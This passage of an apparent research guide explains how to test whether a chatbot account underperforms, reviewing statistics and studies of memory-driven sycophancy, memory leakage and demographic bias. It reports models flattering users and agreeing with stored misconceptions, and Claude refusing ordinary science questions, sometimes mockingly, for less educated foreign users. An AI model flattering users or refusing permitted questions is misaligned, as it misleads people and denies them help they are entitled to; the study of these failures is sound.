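The last two rows look alike from a single account. The tester can use the model to locate a failure, but still needs memory switches, transplants and placebos to find its cause.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this type of model with terms for prompt wording, temperature and the AI judge that scores the answers. In a safety test with three judges, differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the final estimate, and disagreements over particular answers added 16.7%. In the safety test and a second application, on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such factors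 were 53% to 70% too small. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, because a judge that scores harshly will tend to score the new answers harshly too.

Kaplan found that the judge contributed much less, between 2% and 16% of the variability. But Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, which measures only that judge's consistency. This figure is closer to the one needed for comparing accounts, because a single judge's harshness affects every account equally and cancels out. The judge's bias doesn't cancel out if the judge reacts to something that differs between accounts, such as a warmer tone in personalised answers.

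### Reworking the Stanford three-account check

The Stanford audit also compared accounts under the same conditions, running its social-bias test on three blank accounts per product. ChatGPT's accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The researchers applied a chi-square test and reported p = 0.08, meaning that if all three accounts had the same accuracy, a spread at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

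The calculation can be repeated from the rounded scores. With 600 answers per account, they imply about 37, 56 and 37 wrong answers. If the accounts had the same error rate, each would be expected to have about 43. The chi-square statistic is 5.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. Rounding and a few unscorable answers could explain some of the gap between 0.05 and 0.08, but apparently not all of it.

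Whichever figure is right, the test doesn't suit the data. It treats the 600 answers as independent, but they come from 200 questions asked three times. An account that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so three runs of one question carry less information than three different questions. This would make the test overconfident if each account had received its own set of questions, but every account answered the same 200, so a hard question lowered all three scores about equally and the difficulty cancels out. The test greatly overestimates the run-to-run noise that remains.

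The audit's repeat-agreement figures give a rough estimate of how much the chi-square test overstates the noise. For a question with failure rate *q*, the variance of a single run is *q*(1 − *q*), and two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). GPT 5.3 Instant's runs agreed 94.5% of the time on these questions and disagreed 5.5% of the time, so the average variance was half of 5.5%, or 0.0275. The chi-square test instead uses the variance for the pooled failure rate of 7.2%, which is 0.072 × 0.928, or 0.067. The actual variance was therefore about 0.41 times what the test assumed. Dividing the chi-square statistic of 5.9 by 0.41 gives about 14, which lowers p to roughly 0.001.

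The other products support this reading. Their reported p-values were 0.92, 0.98 and 0.96, and three values so close to 1 would be an odd coincidence if the test had the noise right. The same rough correction brings them down to between about 0.2 and 0.6, which is unremarkable. (Claude Sonnet's value is the least certain, because it scored about 84% in this check and 93.1% in the main results, a difference the paper doesn't explain.)

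The evidence that one ChatGPT account did worse is probably stronger than the published p-value suggests. It isn't conclusive, because the correction assumes that answers within a run are independent, and the paper is inconsistent about whether each question had its own chat or all 200 shared one. If they shared one and early answers influenced later ones, the data contain nine independent runs rather than 1,800 independent answers. A cautious analyst would randomly regroup the nine run scores into three sets of three and check how often the spread is as wide as the real one. There are 280 such groupings, so the p-value could be as low as 1/280.

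A real gap of three points might arise even if the model has not been changed. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points between instances of the same server software.

### Pairing by question

When a test uses many prompts, the tester can avoid most of these problems by comparing accounts one question at a time:

1. For each question, calculate the share of runs that failed on each account.
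2. Subtract the control account's share from the affected account's.
3. Average these differences over all the questions.
4. Draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. Do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Step 4 keeps all runs of a question together, so repeats are not counted as new evidence. Paraphrases of the same question also need to be kept together. Kaplan's test used six versions of each of 30 questions, and Kaplan resampled the 30 questions rather than the 180 versions.

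Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued for comparing models on the same questions, and Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, later measured how much this helps. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing results by problem lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because the run-to-run noise in these comparisons is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

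With only a few prompts, the usual formulas become unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals based on the normal distribution with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that these intervals also fail when questions come in related groups. Exact tests, or tests that reshuffle the data as in the nine-run example, are better for small experiments.

### How many runs, and how many accounts

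Suppose controls fail on a prompt 10% of the time and the affected account fails 20% of the time. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. With *n* runs per account, the standard error is the square root of (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/*n*. The difference of 0.10 equals 2.8 standard errors at about 196 runs per account. The slightly more careful standard formula gives 199.

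| Failure rate on the affected account (controls: 10%) | Runs needed per account |
|---|---|
| 15% | 686 |
| 20% | 199 |
| 30% | 62 |
| 50% | about 20 |

Each run is independent and starts in a new chat. At the Stanford audit's limit of 150 queries every three hours, 199 runs on each of two accounts would take about eight hours. A few runs are enough only when the affected account fails most of the time and the controls almost never do. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

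A clean record on a control account is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *r*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 14%, so 20 clean runs rule out only failure rates above that. By the same standard, ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 clean runs, and above 1% takes 299. A finding of "no difference" between two accounts should also be reported with the largest difference consistent with the data. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval, so that readers can judge whether it is small enough.

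More runs can show that two accounts differ, but not that the affected account is unusual, because all accounts may differ a little, as the ChatGPT ones may have done. To call one account an outlier, the tester has to compare it with many others. If the affected account is really no different from *k* controls, each of the *k* + 1 accounts is equally likely to have the worst failure rate. The affected account therefore has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of ranking worst, and no p-value from this ranking can be lower than that. With four controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.20, even with a thousand runs on each account, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls.

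Few people can find 19 well-matched accounts, but a tester can use the affected account as its own control by switching a feature on and off. Suppose the tester plans six sessions, three with memory on and three with it off, in random order. There are 20 possible orders, so the chance that the three sessions with memory on would be the three worst by luck is one in 20 (p = 0.05). That result would show that memory matters on that account, but not how common the problem is. The design works only if no session affects the next.

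### Accounts and prompts picked because they failed

Testers notice the affected account because it failed, so it isn't a random sample, and with enough users some accounts will fail repeatedly by chance. If a chatbot mishandles a prompt 5% of the time on every account and a million people each try it three times, about 125 of them will see all three attempts fail and would have good reason to think something was wrong with their account.

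The remedy is to count only runs made after the plan was fixed, which leaves out the original failures. Otherwise the affected account starts with failures already counted against it, and the controls do not. Fresh runs will often show a smaller effect than the original report. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan saw a model's score on one of them fall by about 18 points after training on harmful advice. When Kaplan wrote new questions for that behaviour, the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was too imprecise to prove that selection caused the difference, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers follow up a result because it was large.

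Testing many prompts creates a similar problem. If twenty prompts each have a 5% risk of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A tester can name one main prompt in advance and treat the rest as exploratory, or correct for the number of tests. Wang and colleagues compared website and API accuracy for 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and corrected with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/63, the second with 0.05 × 2/63, and so on. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%. Of the 63 accuracy gaps, 42 remained significant after the correction.

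The number of runs also needs to be set in advance. Someone who checks the totals after every run and stops as soon as the gap looks large will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

### Comparing whole answers

Everything so far reduces an answer to pass or fail. Another family of tests compares the full text, and can detect that two sources are running different models even if both pass. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version to check whether companies that sell access to open models really serve the published weights. It works roughly as follows:

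1. Collect several answers to each prompt from both sources.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Check whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.
4. Shuffle the source labels many times to see how often chance produces as large a gap.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, such as ones compressed to save money or given a hidden watermark. When the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the reference weights.

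*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported worse results. The test's power to detect compressed versions of smaller models never reached 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. The paper also found that different serving software could make two copies of the same model look different. *DiFR* (2025) describes another approach, which checks how each API answer ranks among about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. This requires the trusted copy's internal probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

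Newer methods look for changes over time and cost much less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of token probabilities from 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. Chatbot websites don't show those probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the text. It searches for prompts where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, because even a slight change to the model will change which one is more likely. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest text-only method. It works best at low temperature, but chatbot users usually can't set the temperature.

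For control accounts, these tests are a poor way to look for the failure itself, because a sensitive test will also detect harmless differences between an account with memory and a blank one, such as the use of the person's name. They are more useful when both accounts have memory and custom instructions switched off and receive neutral prompts. A clear difference would then suggest that the provider is serving the two accounts differently, perhaps with another model version, and would give the tester a reason to check routing before blaming anything stored about the user.

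## Failures caused by memory and chat history

Once repeated runs have shown that the affected account fails more often than its controls, memory is a plausible cause to check, since it differs so much between accounts and users often don't know what it contains. The best-studied user-adaptive defect is sycophancy that increases as the system remembers more about the user. A model that would correct a stranger's mistake may accept the same mistake when it appears in a user's stored notes.

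### How a stored belief comes back as an answer

An invented example shows the steps:

1. In March, a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics cured their flu. The chatbot explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses.
2. The memory software saves "User finds antibiotics effective for flu" and leaves out the correction.
3. In November, the user asks for the fastest way to get over flu. The system finds the note, because it is about flu, and adds it to the prompt.
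4. The model suggests asking a doctor for antibiotics.

Older tests of sycophancy usually put the user's view in the prompt, where any reader can see the pressure to agree. The November question contains no opinion, and the pressure comes instead from a note the user may never have seen, since Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saves nearly all its notes without being asked. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of sycophancy, examines whether a model can tell when to use a retrieved memory in its answer and when to ignore or update it.

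Step 2 can also make a claim look more certain than it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the stored memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that had come up in conversation but that the user had never acknowledged. When the agents stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information in 86% to 100% of cases.

### Notes can do more harm than the full conversation

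Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how much the extraction step matters. Their benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices where most people agree on the right answer. For each question, they invented a user with a plausible misconception and had two language models simulate a short conversation between that user and an assistant. They then asked five models the original question on its own, after the full conversation, and with notes extracted from the conversation by Mem0, MemOS or Zep, which are commercial services that developers use to add memory to their chatbots.

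The main score covers only questions that the model first answered correctly without any context. It is the share of these on which the model switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
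| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The first row is a same-condition comparison, in which GPT-5.2 drifted to the wrong answer about 1% of the time even without a misconception present. On the moral questions, Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens and did about seven times as much damage as the whole conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, reached 69.8%.

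The effect on science and medicine was far smaller. A model that has learned a fact has a reason to reject a note that contradicts it, but it may treat a stored moral view as the standard the user wants it to apply. The test was also harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because each memory store held notes from only one conversation, which was about the question being tested. A real account would have many other notes that could also affect the answer.

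Bensal and colleagues then tested conversations in which the assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it. The failure rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep and from 43.7% to 31.0% with MemOS. With Mem0 it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, apparently because Mem0 builds its notes from the user's side of the conversation and so omits the assistant's correction. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

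The notes could also improve answers. When the invented user was right and the model was initially wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the right answer on 87% of the moral questions. The model gave the stored view a lot of weight whether or not it was true.

To check whether a stored belief is causing a failure, a tester can hold the same conversation on two new control accounts, with the user conceding the point at the end on only one of them. If the failure later appears only on the account where the user did not concede, the stored belief is the likely cause.

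The way the system presents a memory matters too. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model either the original conversation or the extracted notes, with either a minimal prompt or the prompt they used for memories. These are the failure rates on moral questions:

| | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation, as a block of text | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

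Replacing the conversation with notes raised the failure rate by 10 to 15 points, and the memory prompt added 4 to 9 points. Even the lowest resulting rate is about twice GPT-5.2's 5.7% rate when it received the conversation as ordinary dialogue turns. Because format alone can double the failure rate, someone who tests a suspect memory through the API should copy the product's format as closely as possible.

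The notes' omissions seem to matter more than their length. When summaries of different lengths replaced the notes, the failure rate showed no steady trend with length, and on moral questions it averaged 57% of the rate with notes. Passing the assistant's replies to Mem0 along with the user's messages cut its failure rate from 41.0% to 20.3%, although Mem0 then tended to record the correction as one of the user's own views. A summary that covered both speakers, at roughly the length of the usual notes, brought the rate down to 12.8%. Neither change hurt the model's score on a separate test of recall. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions was less effective, leaving the rate at 26.5%, and slightly reduced recall.

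These results indicate that much of the cause lies in software that accounts share. With the same model, conversation and question, changing how the notes were written removed more than two-thirds of the failures. In a live product, this would be a conditional fault, appearing only on accounts whose notes contained a relevant misconception.

### What happened with real users' chats

The conversations in MIST are synthetic, and human raters found some of them not fully realistic. Jain and colleagues used real chats that their 38 students had over two weeks with a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini. The chats averaged about 34,000 tokens per person. They looked for agreement sycophancy, which is excessive approval of the user, and perspective sycophancy, which is excessive reflection of the user's viewpoint, such as explaining a policy from the user's political position.

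To measure agreement, they asked five models for advice on ten everyday disputes. They adapted the disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only cases in which the forum had decided that the poster had. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

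The table shows each model's rate without context, followed by the change in percentage points when it received different kinds of context.

| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | User's own chats | Memory profile of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
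| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No rise reported | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini took the user's side about 75% of the time. For the first three models, a condensed profile did much more harm than the chats it came from. Bensal and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and questions. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise given with the profile mattered more than the user's details. The effect of the memory prompt in MIST makes that plausible.

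Llama is the exception, but its figures are less reliable. It produced gibberish with 38% of the users' chats and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers left those cases out.

By contrast, adding chat history made no significant difference, on average, to perspective sycophancy in either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers asked both models to explain one possible policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the student's chat history. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views.

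The researchers had each model describe the student's political views from the chats and asked the student how accurate the description was. When the student called it very accurate, the model's political explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model could infer nothing. How well a model understood the student's personality had no significant effect on agreement. A history that never touches on politics could therefore make a model more flattering without changing its political explanations.

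*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. As the title indicates, personalisation increased the models' affective alignment, but its effect on their epistemic independence depended on the role involved.

### This user's history, or anyone's?

The synthetic chats in Jain and colleagues' study came from a public collection of machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, and contained no personal details. They still made three of the five models more agreeable. GPT 4.1 Mini's agreeableness rose as much as it did with real chats, and Gemini's rose about three-quarters as much.

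However, the researchers did not test a synthetic memory profile, so Gemini's 45-point rise could come from the user's details, the instruction to personalise, or having any profile at all.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did compare profiles. For each invented persona, they tested its own profile and the profile of another persona chosen to be as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The table compares their conditions directly, again counting only agreement with claims that needed correcting.

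| Comparison | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile, against no context | +7.0 (6.5 to 7.4) |
| Different persona's profile, against no context | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.8) |
| Matching profile, against different persona's profile | +6.6 (6.1 to 7.1) |
| Matching persona's chats, against technical chats | +3.2 (2.8 to 3.5) |
| Different persona's chats, against technical chats | +3.7 (3.3 to 4.0) |
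| Technical chats with about 10% personal material, against technical chats alone | +3.8 (3.5 to 4.2) |

The profile had an effect only when it belonged to the right person, whereas chats had an effect even when they were someone else's. A conversation that was only about a tenth personal had as much effect as one that was personal throughout. A profile seems to work through the information it contains about the user, while any personal chat seems to make models more agreeable in general.

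The matching profile was also more likely to be relevant to the message, so the experiment can't show whether the model adapts to who is asking or responds to a relevant remark.

The average effect was modest, with inappropriate agreement rising from about 22% to 29%. The increase was nearly the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims. It was largest for claims about the nature of AI (11.6 points), compared with users' beliefs about themselves (6.0) and factual claims (5.2). Bhattacharjee and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning throughout, so the effect may differ in size in products that reason before answering.

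### What a 97% failure rate measures

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures. They gave 18 models lists of about ten invented memories and asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate across models was 97.8% on the 200 questions designed to test sycophancy, and 53% on another 200 that tested whether memories leaked into unrelated topics.

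These rates don't measure how often a user should expect a failure, because the researchers selected the benchmark's questions for making models fail. Their automated search generated combinations of memories and questions, tried them on three models and kept refining the ones that caused failures. They then checked the best candidates on three other models and had people review every item for realism. The checks show that the failures carry over to new models and that the situations are plausible. But Pulipaka and colleagues also suggest that the sycophancy results approximate the risk in real use, which seems too strong for questions selected in this way.

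The scoring also raises the figures. Each model answered every question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure on that question. If only one answer counts, the medians fall to about 87% for sycophancy and 28% for leakage. For GPT-5.2, which had the lowest rates, the sycophancy figure falls from 59% to 36%. If its three answers had been independent, a 36% failure rate would have produced at least one failure on 74% of questions. The actual figure was 59%, so failures clustered on certain questions.

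The benchmark's two control experiments are more useful for diagnosing an account. In one, the researchers removed the memories, and the average sycophancy failure rate across five models fell to about 30%. That figure may still be too high, because the automated judge saw the memories and could have marked an answer as sycophantic when it only happened to match a belief the model had never received. Blind scoring prevents this kind of error.

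In the other experiment, the researchers took a sample of 50 questions and replaced the memories with ones from other, randomly chosen items. Sycophancy rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across the models, fell to between 6% and 42%. As with the mismatched profiles, most of the harm occurred only when the memories fitted the question.

### When a memory turns up in the wrong place

Leakage can make an answer worse even when the model doesn't flatter the user. For example, a user might ask how to help a friend with insomnia and get advice based on the user's own anxiety about exams. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this pattern, in which a model applies the user's characteristics to another person, caused failures about 45% of the time on questions where it could arise. Memories about education were especially likely to distort answers about health, with a failure rate of around 61%.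 Failure rates from leakage ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of the Chinese model Qwen3, a wider spread than for sycophancy.

A single saved note that leaks into responses on every topic can make an account fail on many unrelated prompts, which a tester could mistake for a server fault. The tester can tell the two apart by switching memory off.

Providers can't easily fix the problem by filtering memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only those memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But on 100 further questions that the model needed memories to answer well, failures rose from 20% to 97%. A model can also be good at using memories and still be sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of those 100 questions but all 200 of the sycophancy questions.

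### What a blank control account would have shown

None of these four studies tested the built-in memory of a consumer chatbot. Jain and colleagues say they couldn't, because providers don't offer it through the API. Bensal and colleagues came closest, using notes from memory services that real products can use. The table compares what a blank control account would have shown with what a placebo would have added.

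| Study and measure | Where the memory came from | No memory | User's own memory | Someone else's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Real chats, condensed by the researchers and sent through the API | 30% | About 75% | Not tested for profiles |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, average of 14 models | Profiles of invented people, placed before the question | About 22% | About 29% | About 22% |
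| Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 on moral questions | Invented chats, processed by Mem0's commercial service | 1% | 41% | Not tested |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, sycophancy questions | Invented notes, placed in the model's instructions | About 30% | 59% to 100% | 6% to 42% |

Given enough runs, a blank control account would have revealed the problem in every case. Smaller effects need more runs. Detecting a rise from 22% to 29% on a single prompt, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 600 runs per account, while the larger effects would show up within a few dozen.

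A difference from a blank account doesn't show how much of the change comes from the stored note suspected of causing the failure. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measures how often models leave out information that a user needs for a decision when their memory contains a stored preference. Gemini left it out 16% of the time with no memory, 40% with a long memory that didn't contain the preference, and 63% with the preference buried in that long memory. Someone using only a blank control would attribute the whole 47-point increase to the preference, but it added only 23 points beyond the effect of the long memory.

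The most direct evidence about a live product comes from the company that runs it. After withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in spring 2025, OpenAI discussed the role of memory in *Expanding on sycophancy*. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but wrote that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI could observe real accounts, which none of the academic researchers could, but it gave no figures. It was also describing ChatGPT's memory at the time, which it has since rebuilt.

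## Failures caused by who the model thinks the user is

Account state, such as a saved note or custom instruction, may also include the user's name, job, education, nationality or politics, and a model can infer some of these from the way a person writes. Any of these details might explain why an account gets worse answers than others, even if its memory contains no mistaken beliefs.

It can be appropriate for a model to answer two users differently. A nurse and a teenager may need different explanations of the same drug, and a model that adjusts its vocabulary for them is tailoring its answer. The model is giving worse service if a user's trait has no bearing on the right answer but leads to one that is less accurate, less complete or harder to get. The tester should decide which traits matter before seeing any answers, because almost any difference can look like prejudice afterwards.

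### Names rarely matter by themselves

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They then asked a language model to pick out pairs of answers that reflected a harmful stereotype, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary a nurse. When the researchers told this model which group had received each answer, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the group labels. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

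The researchers also had to allow for chance. Suppose men and women who ask for project ideas each get engineering projects half the time and teaching projects half the time. In a quarter of random pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

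Measured this way, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs for random English prompts. The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had the highest rate, exceeding 2% when users asked for a story. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task.

A low average can hide a larger effect on a particular prompt. One user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the mix of answers changed with the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared. This is another reason to copy a failed prompt exactly.

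Newer models can show stereotypes about names in the characters they invent without applying them to users. In an informal 2026 test, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 gave invented characters named José incomes of about $42,000 and those named Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. The models adjusted book and travel recommendations to hints about a user's gender, but tailoring is easier to defend there.

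### Different signals of the same identity give different results

Eloundou and colleagues studied only names, but users reveal their identity in other ways. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. They looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. Names in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) produced significant differences in only one combination, real conversation histories in nine, and explicit statements by the user in 20.

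Some of these differences were plainly worse service. When the models judged whether medical claims were true, they could be more than five percentage points less accurate for non-binary users than for men, although the facts were the same. Other differences are harder to classify. Advice to see a doctor was over ten percentage points more common for users who said they were older. Doctors had checked that the right answers didn't depend on such traits, but extra caution with an older patient is at least understandable.

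*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how a user's race is signalled can reverse the direction of a measured racial gap. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, signalling race through names, dialect, past chats or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave gaps in opposite directions. A test using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority about the direction of the gap 32% of the time.

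One reason is that the models often didn't pick up the identity the researchers meant to convey. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, but less than 10% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from past chats. A signal can also change the answer without revealing the user's identity. OLMo 2, one of the open models, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. Presumably the wording itself affected its answers.

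A tester can check whether the wording or the account causes a failure by sending the original prompt and a version in standard English from both the affected account and a control account. If the original wording fails on both accounts and the standard version works on both, the wording is the trigger. If both versions fail only on the affected account, the cause is more likely something tied to that account.

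### Political leanings in ChatGPT

Most of these experiments sent requests through an API, but Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, used ChatGPT itself, with three new accounts and GPT-4o. They created a Republican-leaning and a Democratic-leaning user, each from four statements on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that never named a party. They gave ChatGPT each set of statements in two ways, through custom instructions and through conversations that it saved to memory. A neutral version had no custom instructions or saved conversations. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

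| Question | How the answers differed |
|---|---|
| Three things to improve America | Clearly. Republican custom instructions led to border barriers and merit-based immigration, Democratic ones to electoral reform and clean energy |
| Three things to improve the world | Clearly. Republican custom instructions led to church programmes and national sovereignty, Democratic ones to climate action and universal education |
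| Three biggest problems in the world | Partly. All the answers named inequality, but climate change came first only in the Democratic and neutral ones |
| Immigration and national identity | Mainly in emphasis. The Republican answers dwelt more on tensions and costs |
| Whether voter registration should be necessary | Slightly. All supported it, but the Republican answers didn't discuss problems with the current system |
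| Effects of climate change | Little |
| Scientific developments in March 2025 | Little |
| News from March 2025 | A lot, but with no link to politics |

None of the four statements mentioned borders or churches. ChatGPT apparently inferred a broader political outlook from them and answered accordingly.

The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers asked most questions only once in each condition, so they couldn't measure how much two answers from the same condition, such as two neutral ones, would differ. They measured word overlap, the share of distinct words that two answers have in common. The two Democratic versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.30, compared with 0.24 or 0.25 when a Republican version was paired with a Democratic one. But the two Republican versions had an overlap of only 0.23, so they were no more alike than answers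 to users with opposite politics. The content is better evidence, because border security and church programmes appeared where one would expect them.

The two memory accounts also had different histories. ChatGPT saved the Democratic user's support for diversity programmes after a single message. After 20 messages, it still hadn't saved the Republican user's opposition to them and had responded with counterarguments instead. It saved that view only when the researchers told it to remember. The Republican account therefore contained far more disagreement, which may also have affected later answers.

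When a question has no single right answer, it can be reasonable to tailor suggestions to a user's values. Leaving out known problems with voter registration is harder to defend, because the user loses relevant information. OpenAI's own standard is stricter. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the company wants ChatGPT to be "objective by default", so a political slant that nobody asked for would count as a fault even if every sentence were true.

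### Education and nationality

Worse service is easier to recognise when questions have fixed answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested three models from 2024 by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the biographies of users from the same country differed only in education. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over four runs.

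| User's biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, but by only four for the less educated American and less than one for the highly educated Iranian. The two traits together lowered accuracy far more than either did alone, so a tester who started from a highly educated American and varied one trait at a time would have missed most of the drop.

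GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. With another set of biographies, its science score fell by two to three points for less educated users, regardless of their country.

A blank control alone would also mislead for Llama. The model scored 21 points below its blank control when the user was a highly educated American, a larger drop than for a less educated American. Any biography before the question seems to have interfered with this small model's answers.

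Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. Claude declined to discuss subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and the 9/11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for others. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. Some of these refusals imitated broken English.

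None of this is tailoring, because simpler language would not have changed the correct choice. But the biographies were blunt. The researchers generated several of them by asking GPT-4 to describe someone "very uneducated", sometimes adding that the person spoke poor English. The results show that a model can fail this way, but not how often current chatbots do so with real users.

### Wealth and social position

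A user's profile can also change how a model interprets someone else's feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks how Kevin will feel about an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles, differing in such things as family background, connections and wealth. Nine annotators looked for questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, and the researchers removed nine of the original 42. The remaining differences in the models' answers between profiles are therefore hard to defend as tailoring, particularly because the questions are about other people.

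| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
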